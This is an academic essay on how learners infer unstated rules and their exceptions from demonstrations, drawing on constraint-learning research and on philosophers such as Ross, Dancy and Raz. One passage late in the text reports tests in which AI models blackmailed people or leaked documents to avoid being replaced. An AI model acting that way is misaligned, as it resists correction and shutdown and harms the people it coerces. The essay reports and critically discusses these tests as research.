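No set of learned rules covers every act, so a learner needs a default for the rest, which philosophers call a closure principle. The principle of Natural Liberty permits whatever the rules do not forbid, while Residual Prohibition forbids whatever they do not permit. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, predicted that people would choose between the two by considering why a teacher had stated those particular rules. For example, a museum that asks visitors not to touch two statues implies that they may touch the rest, while one that invites them to touch two statues implies that they may not touch the others.

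Their experiments confirmed this. Participants who learned prohibitions inferred Natural Liberty, and those who learned permissions inferred Residual Prohibition. Those who learned one rule of each kind tended towards Natural Liberty. However, people were less inclined to assume that an unmentioned act was permitted if it could cause harm.

Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the experiment with 120 adults and extended it to 103 children aged 4 to 6. Participants heard about a farm where an older mouse teaches the others two rules, one about the red barn and one about the yellow barn. They judged whether a mouse called Marky could visit the green barn.

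| The two rules | Adults' average rating of the visit (1 = not permissible, 6 = permissible) | Children who said the visit was okay |
|---|---|---|
| Mice may visit these barns | 1.93 | 11 of 34 |
| Mice must not visit these barns | 5.74 | 25 of 35 |
| Mice must visit these barns | 4.02 | 10 of 33 |

*Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) reports a study in which 115 adults and 120 children learned obligations or prohibitions for a character called Marky. After learning obligations, most adults seemed to think he could do as he liked once he had met them, although their average rating was not clearly above the midpoint of the scale. Most children thought he could go only where the obligations required. Even children who had learned only prohibitions were restrictive about other acts until the age of five.

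Demonstrations resemble permissions more than prohibitions, since each walk along the path shows one thing that people may do. If a guide deliberately showed visitors the permitted routes, they could reasonably infer that the other routes were forbidden. But people walking to the library don't choose their routes to teach anyone the rules, so a learner that applies Residual Prohibition to their walks is mistaking them for deliberate teaching.

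### When the examples are permitted acts

Suppose there are ten equally good ways across the college grounds. If the porter tells off five people who used only four of these ways between them, the size principle favours a ban on those four over a ban on all ten by 98 to 1, just as it favoured the four-sided die. But if five people use only those four ways and the porter says nothing, the same calculation favours the hypothesis that only those four are permitted over the hypothesis that all ten are. The principle therefore keeps the set of forbidden acts as small as the examples allow when the examples are labelled violations, but makes the ban as broad as possible when they are silent compliance, because it then keeps the set of permitted acts small.

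Scobee and Sastry use the same calculation in maximum-likelihood constraint inference. When all routes have equal rewards, the likelihood of a constraint depends only on how many routes it leaves open, so their formula becomes the size principle. They warn against the absurd solution of forbidding everything that nobody was seen to do, which corresponds to a rule that forbids ribbons to only four islanders.

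The effect is weaker when rewards differ, because a route counts in proportion to how likely people were to take it. In the lawn example, the path had a reward of -4 and the route round the back of the library a reward of -9. If the learner already knows that the lawn is forbidden, ten walks along the path are only about 7 per cent more likely if the back route is forbidden too. This advantage grows with more walks, reaching 98 to 1 after about 680. By then, four or five people would probably have gone round the back if it were allowed, so their absence is good evidence of a ban, provided the rewards are exactly right. But if the back route's reward were really -12, slightly worse than the learner assumed, probably nobody would have taken it anyway, so with enough data a small error about what people like can make the learner confident of a rule.

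Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule avoids this because its measure of fit depends on the share of walks that follow each route, not on the number of walks the learner has seen. The learner therefore still treats the back route as allowed after thousands of walks, but it would also miss a real ban on that route.

Other methods do tend towards broad bans. Kim and colleagues explain that this happens when the learner uses a policy that occasionally tries everything, as many learners do. The policy then visits every place it can reach, including places the expert never went. Since the constraint is supposed to separate the policy's behaviour from the expert's, the learner has an incentive to forbid all those places, and it ends up forbidding "all untaken rather than just unsafe" behaviour. Their remedy is to pool demonstrations from many tasks, which gives the learner more examples of what is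 permitted. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes another remedy, a penalty for forbidding too much. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* accepts a mild form of the tendency. Its method gives undemonstrated actions lower values than demonstrated ones, so the agent seldom chooses them.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) adopt the broad ban on purpose in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. They assume that demonstrators keep certain average costs within limits, but not that the learner knows what the demonstrators want. If two people both stay within the limits, someone who copies each of them half the time will too. The learner therefore treats any mixture of the demonstrated behaviour as safe, and everything else as unsafe. Suppose two walkers differ only in how long they spend on the gravel,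 with one averaging two minutes a trip and the other four. The learner may spend three minutes on it, but not five. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of behaviour is guaranteed to be safe, because for any behaviour outside the set, some constraint fits all the demonstrations but forbids that behaviour.

Kim and colleagues object that such a learner mostly repeats what experts have done and may perform very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues found that their learned constraints transferred to new tasks in grid worlds and a driving simulator, and proved that the learner eventually loses no performance if the demonstrations are good and varied enough. The objection therefore applies mainly when demonstrations are few or similar.

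A learner that knows the demonstrators' aims can be less restrictive. Chou and colleagues treat a route as a violation only if it would have served the demonstrator better than the one taken. The back route is worse than the path, so walks along the path give no reason to forbid the back route. The method can also identify places that every constraint consistent with the evidence forbids, and a ban on only those places is certain to be no broader than the true one. Zhang and colleagues similarly use their simulated improvements on the expert's behaviour in place of the violations that the data lack. But no porter has objected to any of these imagined acts. The learner labels them as violations because it assumes that the expert would otherwise have done them.

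The two kinds of evidence would work well together. If the porter objects to people on the grass and ignores those on every paved route, a learner can infer that the rule must cover the grass and probably doesn't cover the paved routes. But a learner that had seen nobody on the lawn in August would still need some prior expectation about whether the rule applied then. People bring an inclination towards inclusive rules and, as adults, a presumption of liberty. A constraint learner's prior expectations come from its designer's choices, such as a list of candidate constraints, a penalty on large ones or a threshold for adding more.

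An overly broad ban may cause little more than some long detours for a robot that only has to avoid trouble. Being too broad is a more serious fault in a norm, because people use norms to criticise each other. A visitor who walks round the back of the library has done nothing wrong, even if none of the walkers in the recordings went that way.

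## Can exceptions be learned from demonstrations?

Most norms have exceptions. People who accept the college's rule about its lawn would still expect a medic to run across the grass to reach someone who has collapsed. Philosophers call a norm defeasible if it holds by default but gives way to certain other considerations. A learner acquiring the lawn rule from behaviour has to work out both that people keep off the grass and when they may walk on it.

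### One medic among eleven walkers

Suppose ten people take the path, as before, and then a student collapses outside the library. An eleventh person, a medic, runs from the gate straight across the lawn.

A hard constraint cannot allow for the medic's exception. Scobee and Sastry's method therefore has to permit the medic's route, which leaves the ten detours unexplained again.

A soft constraint does survive. If crossing carries a penalty $p$, it is worth $-2-p$, against $-4$ for the path, so the odds of crossing are $e^{2-p}$. The recordings show one crossing for every ten detours. The penalty that fits them best therefore satisfies

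$$e^{2-p}=\frac{1}{10},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=2+\ln 10\approx 4.3.$$

A commuter who is late for a train would gain 5 extra units by crossing the lawn. Crossing is then worth $-2+5-4.3=-1.3$ to her, which is 2.7 more than the path. The learner predicts that she will cross with a probability of about 0.94, and a robot in her position would usually cross too. The learner has inferred a penalty for crossing, but not which crossings are justified. It would have inferred the same penalty if the eleventh walker had been a bored student.

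The nominal reward is partly at fault, because it counts only minutes and so gives the medic no special reason to hurry. If the designer adds 20 units for reaching the patient quickly, any penalty between about 8 and 18 fits all eleven walks almost perfectly. The commuter crosses 27 per cent of the time with a penalty of 8 and almost never with a penalty of 18. This is a great improvement, but it comes from the designer, who has told the learner that an emergency is worth 20 units and a train only 5. Even with a penalty of 18, a walker would cross to win a bet worth 25 units.

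### Overridden, or not in force

The medic's crossing could be compatible with the norm in two ways. Perhaps the norm does not apply in emergencies, so nothing counted against crossing. Or perhaps it did apply, and something more important overrode it.

The classic account of how one duty can override another comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*. Ross thought he could break a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose if doing so would prevent a serious accident. The duty to keep promises would still count, but the duty to relieve distress would be "more of a duty" in the circumstances. Ross called each of these a prima facie duty, meaning that an act of that kind would be one's actual duty if it had no other morally significant features. His list, which he did not claim was complete, included keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude,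 justice, doing good, improving oneself and not harming others. He gave no formula for resolving conflicts between these duties. He thought one has to study the situation until one forms a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which duty is the most pressing.

Ross argued against two simpler views. Kant held that some duties, such as keeping promises, never give way to the duty to relieve distress. G. E. Moore held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Ross replied to Moore that he would not hesitate to keep a promise if helping someone to whom he had promised nothing would do an equal amount of good.

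A soft constraint resembles a prima facie duty with a numerical weight, but it can be outweighed by gains that the agent has no duty to pursue. Ross thought that a trivial promise gives way when the good at stake is very great. But in his account duties give way to other duties, and he thought it far from clear that we have a duty to produce pleasure for ourselves. The soft constraint counts the medic's gain and the commuter's in the same units, although only the medic has a competing duty.

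Some exceptions do not involve a conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes a proposal by Mark Lance and Margaret Little on which "lying is wrong" holds only in normal conditions. Those conditions may be missing when a murderer at the door asks where a friend is hiding, or when everyone is playing a game in which deception is part of the fun. In the game, the rule against lying no longer serves a purpose.

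The same happens to the lawn rule when the college holds a garden party on the grass. The guests need no excuse for walking on it, whereas the medic has an excuse but may still owe the gardener an explanation, and she should not trample more grass than she has to. In both cases, the recordings show only people on the grass. Footage of the medic walking back by the path once the patient is safe would suggest that she still respects the rule, but it would not show whether the rule applied during the emergency, because a rule that had lapsed would be back in force by then.

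### Two defaults and a priority

In ordinary logic, a new premise never removes a conclusion. If "there is a lawn here" implies "keep off", it still does so after someone collapses. Default logic drops this feature, and John Horty used it in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) to build a theory of how reasons support actions. The medic's case needs two defaults and a ranking:

$$\begin{aligned}\delta_1&:\ \text{there is a lawn in the way}\rightarrow\text{keep off it}\\ \delta_2&:\ \text{someone beyond the lawn needs urgent help}\rightarrow\text{cross it}\\ \delta_1&<\delta_2\end{aligned}$$

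A situation triggers a default if the part before the arrow is true. A triggered default is defeated if the situation also triggers a higher-ranking default with the opposite conclusion. An ordinary day triggers only $\delta_1$, so one should keep off. When the student collapses, both defaults are triggered and $\delta_2$ defeats $\delta_1$, so one should cross. Without the ranking, the theory would support either conclusion. The commuter's need to catch her train triggers no other default, so she should keep off, however much time she would save.

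The garden party instead requires what philosophers call undercutting, which Horty's theory also covers. A consideration undercuts a default when it cancels the default without supporting the opposite conclusion. A third default could state that $\delta_1$ does not count if there is a party on the lawn. No default would then require people to keep off the grass or to walk on it.

This notation distinguishes cases that a single penalty conflates, but a strict ranking can be too crude. If $\delta_2$ covered all requests for help, people would have to cross the lawn to help a friend with a crossword. Limiting it to urgent requests prevents this, but somebody then has to decide which requests are urgent, a decision Ross left to judgement.

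### Can anyone list the exceptions?

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, doubts that adding such qualifications can ever be enough. Particularism is the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he argues that a feature that counts in favour of one act may be irrelevant to another, or even count against it. For example, if something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But suppose you know that a drug has swapped these two colours in your vision, so that you see blue objects as red. The red appearance is then a reason to believe that the object is blue.

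Dancy applies the same argument to promises. A promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but perhaps not if the act is immoral. So the reason might instead be "I promised, and the act is not immoral". This fails if the promise was made under threat, so one has to add that there was no duress, and the additions have no obvious stopping point. Even if they did stop, Dancy thinks the result would not be a reason. The absence of threats is an enabling condition, which allows the promise to count in favour of the act but does not itself count in favour of it.

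The student's collapse is a reason to run across the lawn, but not if she is acting in a play outside the library. It becomes a reason again if she really has fainted during the play. Such exceptions to exceptions are not unusual, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*.

Generalists, who oppose Dancy, reply that reasons can depend on context in a regular way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that people could judge new cases reliably only if a finite number of considerations mattered and a finite number of conditions could strengthen or cancel them. Critics answer that people gain knowledge in other areas without such principles, or that even a wise person's moral skill may fail in completely new circumstances.

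The generalists' view is more encouraging for a learner because there would be a finite, though possibly very large, set of exceptions to find. But Dancy's view does not rule out learning from examples. He compares moral competence to knowing the word "and", which people use correctly in "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher" without having a definition that covers both. A neural network trained on many examples may be closer to this kind of competence than a list of defaults would be, though the difficulty would be getting the right examples.

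### Learning the size of the penalty

Glazier and colleagues motivated their soft constraints with the example of a driver who speeds in an emergency, but their experiments contained no emergencies. Simulated demonstrators crossed small grids in which certain squares, colours and moves all carried the same penalty. The learner knew the layout, the nominal reward and the chance that a move would go wrong, which was one in ten. A demonstrator could therefore land on a penalised square by accident.

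The method almost never inferred a penalty where there was none, even from few demonstrations. Glazier and colleagues did not count the penalties it missed, since some would not show up in the demonstrations. In another test, the learner first inferred penalties from 50 demonstrations in one grid and then received 50 more in a grid with a different layout. On average across 50 such pairs of grids, it earned more reward and matched the new demonstrators more closely than a learner that started from scratch.

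These results show that the method can recover what demonstrators would give up to avoid something and apply this in a new place. However, all the demonstrators faced the same penalties and wanted only to reach the goal, so none had a better excuse than the others. The experiments therefore could not show whether the method would distinguish a medic's excuse for breaking a constraint from a commuter's.

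*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) combines the same learning method with a psychological model of choice. The paper illustrates the model with a student choosing lunch in a cafeteria. At each moment the student thinks about either taste or health, and thinks about taste 55 per cent of the time. Preferences build up until time runs out or one dish is far enough ahead, so the same student may choose a burrito one day and a salad the next. On this model, a walker might cross the lawn because she happened to be thinking about the time she would save. This is a plausible account of why people break rules, and the paper's aim was to reproduce human decisions, including irrational ones. But a lapse of attention does not justify crossing, so a learner that copied the lapses would not have learned the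 norm's exceptions.

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee et al., 2022) presents a method that infers a constraint with a budget instead of a penalty, so it can tolerate some violations in the demonstrations. The method requires the reward to be specified in advance.

If the budget allowed one crossing in eleven trips, the medic's run would fit within it. But an agent that maximised its reward would cross the lawn on one trip in eleven even in a year without emergencies, because each crossing saves two minutes.

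### Norms that depend on context

A learner could do better if it knew the demonstrators' circumstances. In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues separate an agent's task from its context, the facts that the agent does not control but that affect which norms are active. Each norm has its own reward function. A neural network scores each norm for the situation, and the agent either follows the highest-scoring norm or maximises an average of the reward functions weighted by their scores. The learner infers both the rewards and the scores from demonstrations.

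In one simulation, a waiter crosses a 15-by-15 grid to reach the kitchen. He should keep away from guests who want nothing, but if any guests want a drink or a snack, he should go to the nearest of them. In the other, a supply car follows a marathon runner. It should drive to a supply point if the runner is resting there and stay away if the runner is only passing. The learner received 500 expert runs in each simulation.

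The new method eventually served the guests about as often as the expert did and learned to avoid the others. In the marathon, it helped the runner as successfully as the expert and seldom got in the way. With five supply points, an older method given the same 500 runs helped less often and had not learned to tell a resting runner from a passing one. The new method's running time grew in proportion to the number of guests or supply points, while that of the three older methods grew exponentially.

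This is much closer to learning an exception than fitting a single penalty is. If the context variables included whether someone has collapsed, the learner could find that people cross the lawn when someone has. It would also distinguish the medic from the commuter, provided the recordings included enough commuters.

But the designers had already solved much of the problem. They told the learner which facts made up the context (such as whether each guest wanted anything) and which features of a place could matter. They also assumed that the experts always complied with the norms. The exceptions were also common. Guests started to want something at random times during the run, so a typical run showed the waiter how to treat both a guest who needed him and one who didn't. The lawn's exception would also be easy to learn if a student collapsed on half of the walks to the library.

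The method also suits norms that lapse better than norms that are overridden. The scores always add up to 1, so one norm can become more active only if others become less active. The waiter's norm of leaving guests alone lapses when a guest wants a drink, but the medic's reason to spare the grass may be as strong as ever and still be weaker than her reason to hurry.

### Which norm wins

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, dealt directly with how one norm overrides another. Their learner starts with a list of norms written in a formal logic and infers a weight for each by observing a demonstrator who cannot satisfy them all. The penalty for breaking a norm is its weight multiplied by the number of time steps for which the demonstrator breaks it, with later steps counting for less. The learner assumes the demonstrator keeps the total penalty as low as possible.

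The test used a three-by-three grid. The demonstrator started in the bottom-left corner and had two norms, which were to be in the top-left square at all times and never to be in the square between those two corners. Moves succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Depending on the weights, the demonstrator would go straight through the forbidden square, go round it through the centre, take the long way round the far side or give up on the top-left square. The learner saw ten runs of ten steps for each of these patterns. The learner's list also included two false norms that required the opposite of the real ones.

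The table shows how many times more weight the avoidance norm had than the norm of being in the top-left square.

| Demonstrator's behaviour | True ratio | Recovered ratio | Did the learner reproduce the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the forbidden square | 1.0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Round through the centre | 3.0 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Round the far side | 11.5 | 11.0 | Yes |
| Gives up on the top-left square | 15.7 | No weight on reaching the square | Not everywhere |

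The learner could not recover the exact weights, because any ratio between about 1.8 and 9.5 would make the demonstrator detour through the centre. Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that more varied demonstrations would narrow this range. In the last case, the learner also gave some weight to a false norm of staying out of the top-left square, which is understandable because the demonstrator never tried to go there.

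This method could make good use of the medic's example. If its list contained "keep off the grass" and "help people in danger", her crossing would show that the second norm had outweighed the first, and the learner could apply this to another lawn. But a single crossing sets only a minimum for the ratio between the weights, so it does not show whether a sprained ankle would also be enough. Because the weights multiply time, they still allow norms to be traded off against each other. The method has no separate reward for saving time, so the designer would have to list "get to the library quickly" as another norm, and a long enough delay could then outweigh the grass.

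Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that the severity of a violation probably does not depend mainly on how long it lasts. They also warn that the computation grows exponentially with the number of norms, which makes it impractical for real systems. The greater limitation for learning exceptions is that someone has to supply the norms. If the list omitted "help people in danger", the learner would have to attribute the medic's run to some other norm, or infer that she gave little weight to keeping off the grass.

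### How rare is too rare?

In all of these simulations, the learner saw plenty of the behaviour it was meant to learn, but real exceptions may be very rare. If an emergency occurs during one walk in 10,000, a learner would need about 30,000 recorded walks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one. If one walker in 200 also crosses out of impatience, those walks would contain about 150 impatient crossings and perhaps three rescues. A learner that looked only at where people walked would base its estimate almost entirely on the impatient crossings.

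But three rescues could be enough if the learner knew which walks took place during an emergency. All three people facing an emergency crossed, whereas walkers normally cross on only one trip in 200. If emergencies made no difference, the chance of all three crossing would be 1 in 8 million. A learner can therefore infer a rare exception, provided it already treats emergencies as a possible exception and the recordings show when they occur.

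Without such a hint, the learner would have to work out what made the medic's walk exceptional. Suppose it differed from the others in five ways: someone had collapsed, the walker was running, she wore a uniform, she carried a bag, and there was an ambulance at the gate. The exception could require any one or more of these features, which gives 31 possibilities. A learner that permitted as few acts as possible would require all five, and would expect an off-duty doctor in jeans to go round by the path. A second rescue, by a nurse with no uniform or bag, would reduce the 31 possibilities to 7, so a few varied rescues can teach a learner more than a hundred identical ones.

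A harder problem is that exceptions come in many kinds. People might cross the lawn to put out a fire, catch a toddler heading for the road or get away from a wasps' nest. A standard statistical estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next case will be of a new kind at roughly the share of past cases that were the only one of their kind. If a college had recorded 20 justified crossings, eight to help someone who was ill and the other twelve each for a different reason, the chance that the next would be for a new reason would be about 60 per cent. More recordings would lower this figure, but perhaps only slowly.

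Frequency is also an unreliable guide to which behaviour is the default. Some particularists accept that certain considerations are reasons by default, relying on an idea of what is normal. Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, argues that "normal" cannot just mean what happens in most cases. How often a default reason holds depends on how the world happens to be. Suppose that during an epidemic the college puts a field hospital beside the library, and for a month most of the people at the gate are medics running across the grass. Keeping off the grass is still the default, and each medic has a special reason for crossing. A learner trained on that month's recordings would probably treat crossing as the default and keeping off as the exception.

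### How people judge queue-jumping

People rarely see anyone run across a college lawn to save a life, yet they would know at once that doing so is acceptable. They must be relying on something besides how often they have seen exceptions. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2022) investigated this in *Flexibility in Moral Cognition*, using the rule against jumping a queue. Most people accept exceptions to this rule, such as going to the front of a deli queue to replace a dropped spoon.

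The researchers showed online participants videos of a game in which eight characters queue for water. A well serves one character at a time, but a stream may have room for all of them. In some scenes, a queue was needed to give everyone a fair turn, while in others everyone could have gone straight to the water without getting in each other's way. Either one, several or all eight characters left the queue, and 58 participants judged whether it was morally acceptable for a particular character to leave. The table shows how often they judged it acceptable.

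| | One leaves | Three or four leave | All eight leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue needed for fairness | 28% | 57% | 72% |
| Queue not needed | 89% | 97% | 95% |

Nobody thought that leaving the queue was always wrong, so the participants were not simply applying the rule. The delay that the queue-jumpers caused did not explain the difference between the two kinds of scene either. In a second study, the total time was the same in every scene, and the other characters had committed in advance either to stay in the queue or to leave it, so one person's departure could not lead others to follow. Participants still accepted leaving the queue only 20 per cent of the time when the queue was needed, compared with 72 per cent when it wasn't.

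The third study tested the researchers' own explanation that people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. They made 13 video scenes, some deliberately unclear, and stopped each one before the outcome. One group of 47 people judged whether leaving the queue was acceptable. Another group of 54 rated how much better or worse off everyone would be if all the characters felt free to leave. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.84. The participants had not seen the scenes before, so they could not have memorised the answers.

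A correlation across 13 scenes does not prove that people reason this way, and queueing is only one rule, arguably closer to convention than to morality. Participants also became more tolerant as more characters left the queue, so how common a violation was may have affected their judgement, although once all eight have left there is no queue to stand in. Still, the explanation fits the lawn case rather well. The grass would hardly be damaged if everyone crossed whenever somebody's life was in danger, but it would soon be gone if everyone crossed whenever it was worth 5 units to them. The medic therefore passes the test and the commuter fails it, regardless of how often such people have crossed before.

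Asking what would happen if everyone did the same gives different answers depending on how one describes the act. A commuter crossing a lawn could say that she is doing so because she is late for the 8.14 on the first Tuesday in March, and the lawn would survive if everyone in that position did the same. Dancy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this special pleading and observes that one can always find some difference between one's own act and a plain duty. A learner would need to know which differences matter.

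A program that simulates the water game could carry out part of the test. It could rerun each scene with all eight characters leaving the queue, and so identify an acceptable exception that no demonstrator had shown it. But it would need a criterion for judging the results. Kwon and colleagues proposed that the queueing rule exists to treat everyone's claim to the water as equal. They noted that people seldom discuss this purpose, and suggested that people infer it by considering what everyone subject to the rule could agree to. The ten detours round the lawn do not show whether the college wants to protect the grass or to keep noise away from the windows beside it, and the two purposes would excuse different crossings.

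## What is lost when the reasons are missing?

The purpose of a norm settles more than its exceptions. Suppose there are two possible reasons why the college keeps people off its lawn. Either the gardener sowed it in spring and footsteps would crush the seedlings, or monks lie buried under it and walking over them would be disrespectful. People who accept either reason will take the path, so a constraint learner would infer the same forbidden area in both cases. But the two reasons lead to different answers once something changes:

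| Question | Seedlings | Burial ground |
|---|---|---|
| May people cross next winter? | Yes, if the grass has grown strong enough | No |
| May a student fly a drone just above the grass? | Yes, since it touches nothing | Probably not |
| May the gardener dig the lawn up to lay better turf? | Yes | Not without consulting whoever cares for the graves |
| What does someone who crossed owe? | New seed for the footprints | An apology, which new seed can't replace |
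| What would show that the rule is no longer needed? | Well-rooted grass | A record that the monks now lie elsewhere |

If a learner has only the forbidden area, its answers to the first three questions depend on what its designer happened to put in the model. The drone is trespassing if the model records positions on a ground plan but not if it records what touches the grass, and neither choice has anything to do with seedlings or monks.

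Knowing the reason for a rule doesn't settle every dispute about it. Two people who both want to respect the graves may disagree about the drone, but they will know that they are arguing about respect. Knowing the reason also lets people defend the rule. If a walker who is told off for crossing asks why, "you are crushing the seedlings" is an answer, and the walker can dispute it by pointing out that the grass is now ankle-high. "Hardly anyone walks there" gives the walker no reason to stop. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that neither logic-based nor data-based approaches to machine ethics have dealt with the spirit of a norm, which a rigid interpretation often misses.

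### Reasons that exclude other reasons

A norm also affects which competing considerations count. In *Practical Reason and Norms*, Raz (1999) analysed a rule as both a reason to do what it requires and an "exclusionary reason" not to act on certain competing reasons. Adams's *In defense of exclusionary reasons* recounts Raz's example of Colin, who promises his wife that he will decide about their son's schooling only on the basis of the son's interests. The fees and the neighbours' opinions would normally matter, but the promise excludes them. If a private school would be best for the boy, Colin should choose it, even if all the reasons taken together favour a state school.

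Reasons still exist when a rule excludes them. A judge who has to impose a minimum sentence may see good grounds for leniency. The sentencing rule prevents those grounds from counting, however strong they are, but the judge can still regret the sentence because of them. Similarly, if the lawn rule excludes personal convenience, the commuter who is late for her train should not compare her gain with the importance of the grass. Her gain would not count in favour of crossing even if it were ten times as large, though she may still be sorry to miss the train.

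Exclusion also differs from undercutting, which cancels a reason because of something in the situation. Adams illustrates the difference with a hamburger. Its tastiness is a reason for Kelly to eat it. If somebody adds a rotten ingredient, the burger is no longer tasty, so that reason is undercut. If Kelly is a vegetarian, the burger is still as tasty, but that reason is excluded, meaning that tastiness is not the kind of thing that can settle the choice.

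Raz thought exclusionary reasons concern what should motivate people, but critics reply that people cannot choose their motives in this way. Colin can choose a school, but it is doubtful whether he can also choose to do so for his son's sake. Adams accepts this criticism and holds instead that exclusion concerns what can justify a choice. In an American criminal trial, for example, the jury must ignore a confession that the police obtained illegally, even if it is reliable. The confession may still influence the jurors, but it cannot justify a guilty verdict.

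Other philosophers, including Stephen Perry and Emran Mian, argue that what Raz called exclusionary reasons are ordinary reasons. The judge's case could fit this view, since the need to treat all defendants alike is a weighty reason. If they are right, a numerical weight might represent a norm better than Raz's account suggests. But ordinary weighing has trouble with norms under which even an enormous gain of the wrong kind seems irrelevant. A high price does not give a doctor a better excuse for selling a patient's secret. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, considers how far exclusion explains what distinguishes moral duties from ordinary reasons. If it explains much of the difference, a representation that cannot exclude reasons leaves out part of what makes a norm moral.

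### A norm held as a price

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, apply Raz's idea to the training of AI agents. They imagine an agent that negotiates a deal by email and must never disclose the private contents of the messages it handles. This norm has two features that they think a reward cannot convey:

- *Generality*: the norm forbids a type of conduct. It covers forwarding, quoting and paraphrasing, as well as ways of disclosing a message that nobody has thought of yet.
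- *Exclusion*: closing the deal is no reason at all to disclose a message. Disclosure can still be right, for example if a message reveals a threat to someone's safety, but then another norm justifies it and the deal does not.

Training by reward assigns numbers to particular recorded episodes, and it scores task success and compliance with the norm on the same scale. "Do not disclose" therefore becomes "disclosing lowers the reward by this much", which Baum and colleagues call a price. This penalty comes from the cases in which training applied it, and a large enough gain can outweigh it.

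As evidence, they cite tests that placed sixteen leading models in fictional companies, where blackmail or leaking documents was the only way to avoid replacement or reach a goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and the models' reasoning included statements that it was unethical. Since the scenarios offered no legitimate way to succeed, these figures do not show how often models would behave like this in ordinary use. The results also have other possible explanations, such as that the models had never properly learned the norm.

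Baum and colleagues think it is wrong to put a price on breaking norms that protect particular people from being used for someone else's ends, such as the confidentiality norm. They do not object to every price. Most people accept, for example, that a driver in a hurry may occasionally risk a speeding fine. The lawn rule could be of either kind, depending on the reason for it. If it protects seedlings, a price that covers new seed might be enough. If it protects monks' graves, their order would be unlikely to accept a trespass just because the trespasser saved more than the damage was worth.

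Even if a sufficiently detailed reward could produce any pattern of behaviour, including one that looks like exclusion, designing it would require the reasons behind the norm. The reward would have to cancel the gain from a deal whenever a disclosure had helped to bring it about, and those reasons are how someone would know in advance which gains to cancel and when. Baum and colleagues also allow that something like a real constraint might emerge inside a trained network, and claim only that nothing in the reward favours it.

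Baum and colleagues say that their account of norms as prices does not apply to training on demonstrations, because such training does not penalise violations. Constraint learners start from demonstrations, so the account doesn't apply directly to them.

### What carries over to inferred constraints

A soft constraint turns a norm into a penalty. The demonstrations contain no penalties, but the learner adds one to explain why the demonstrators avoid an action, and a large enough gain of any kind can then outweigh it.

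If reaching a patient is worth 20 units, any penalty low enough to let the medic cross the grass would also let a gambler cross to win a bet worth 25. Under a norm that excludes winnings and convenience as reasons to cross, the bet has no weight, so the gambler should keep off the grass however large the bet is. The medic can still cross as long as her patient matters more than the grass.

These numbers also show how demonstrations could provide evidence of exclusion. If a learner saw many medics cross for 20 units and many gamblers refuse to cross for 25, no single penalty for crossing would fit both patterns, provided the learner had those values right. Ten people who each gave up two minutes provide much weaker evidence, because their walks fit a high penalty just as well as a rule that excludes convenience as a reason.

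If its penalty is attached to a feature such as grass, a soft constraint loses less generality than the rewards that Baum and colleagues describe, because it also applies to lawns where nobody has been observed. But the feature may be the wrong one. A penalty on grass is the same for seedlings and old turf, and it does not apply to a grave under gravel.

A hard constraint has the opposite fault. It removes the option of crossing, so no gain can outweigh it, and in this respect it resembles exclusion. But Raz's exclusionary reasons bar only some considerations from counting, whereas a hard constraint rules out the act whatever the reason for it, so it stops the medic as well as the gambler. Baum and colleagues find a similar problem in rewards that always rank a norm above the task. Nothing the task offers can then outweigh the norm, but the ranking also fixes which consideration gives way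 in every context.

### Writing the norm down

Some researchers concluded that machines should represent norms explicitly instead of as rewards. Kasenberg (2017), in *AI Ethics*, gave three reasons. First, some norms depend on history. Whether a tenant has to pay rent today depends on whether he has already paid this month, but a standard reward depends only on the latest action and the states just before and after it. A designer could add "rent paid" to the state, but a program watching tenants wouldn't know in advance that it needed this fact, and recording everything that has happened would make the computation impossible. Second, a reward learned in one environment may mean nothing in another with different states. Third, a reward is a large collection of numbers, which makes it hard to check what the program has learned.

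The first problem affects what people owe after a breach. The rule "If you trod on the seedlings, reseed the patch" applies to someone because of what he did yesterday, so a penalty that depends only on where he is standing today cannot represent it.

*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) argues that basic social coordination and moral reasoning between people and machines require explicit norms. It recommends a hybrid system that still includes learning. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) compares inverse reinforcement learning with the authors' own method, which infers norms written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always" and "until". Some of the demonstrators followed such norms, and others only maximised a reward. The paper argues that inferring norms makes sense even for the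 second kind, and compares this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, whatever goes on inside it. This defends the method as a way of interpreting behaviour, but it also means that the method can attribute a norm to a demonstrator who has none.

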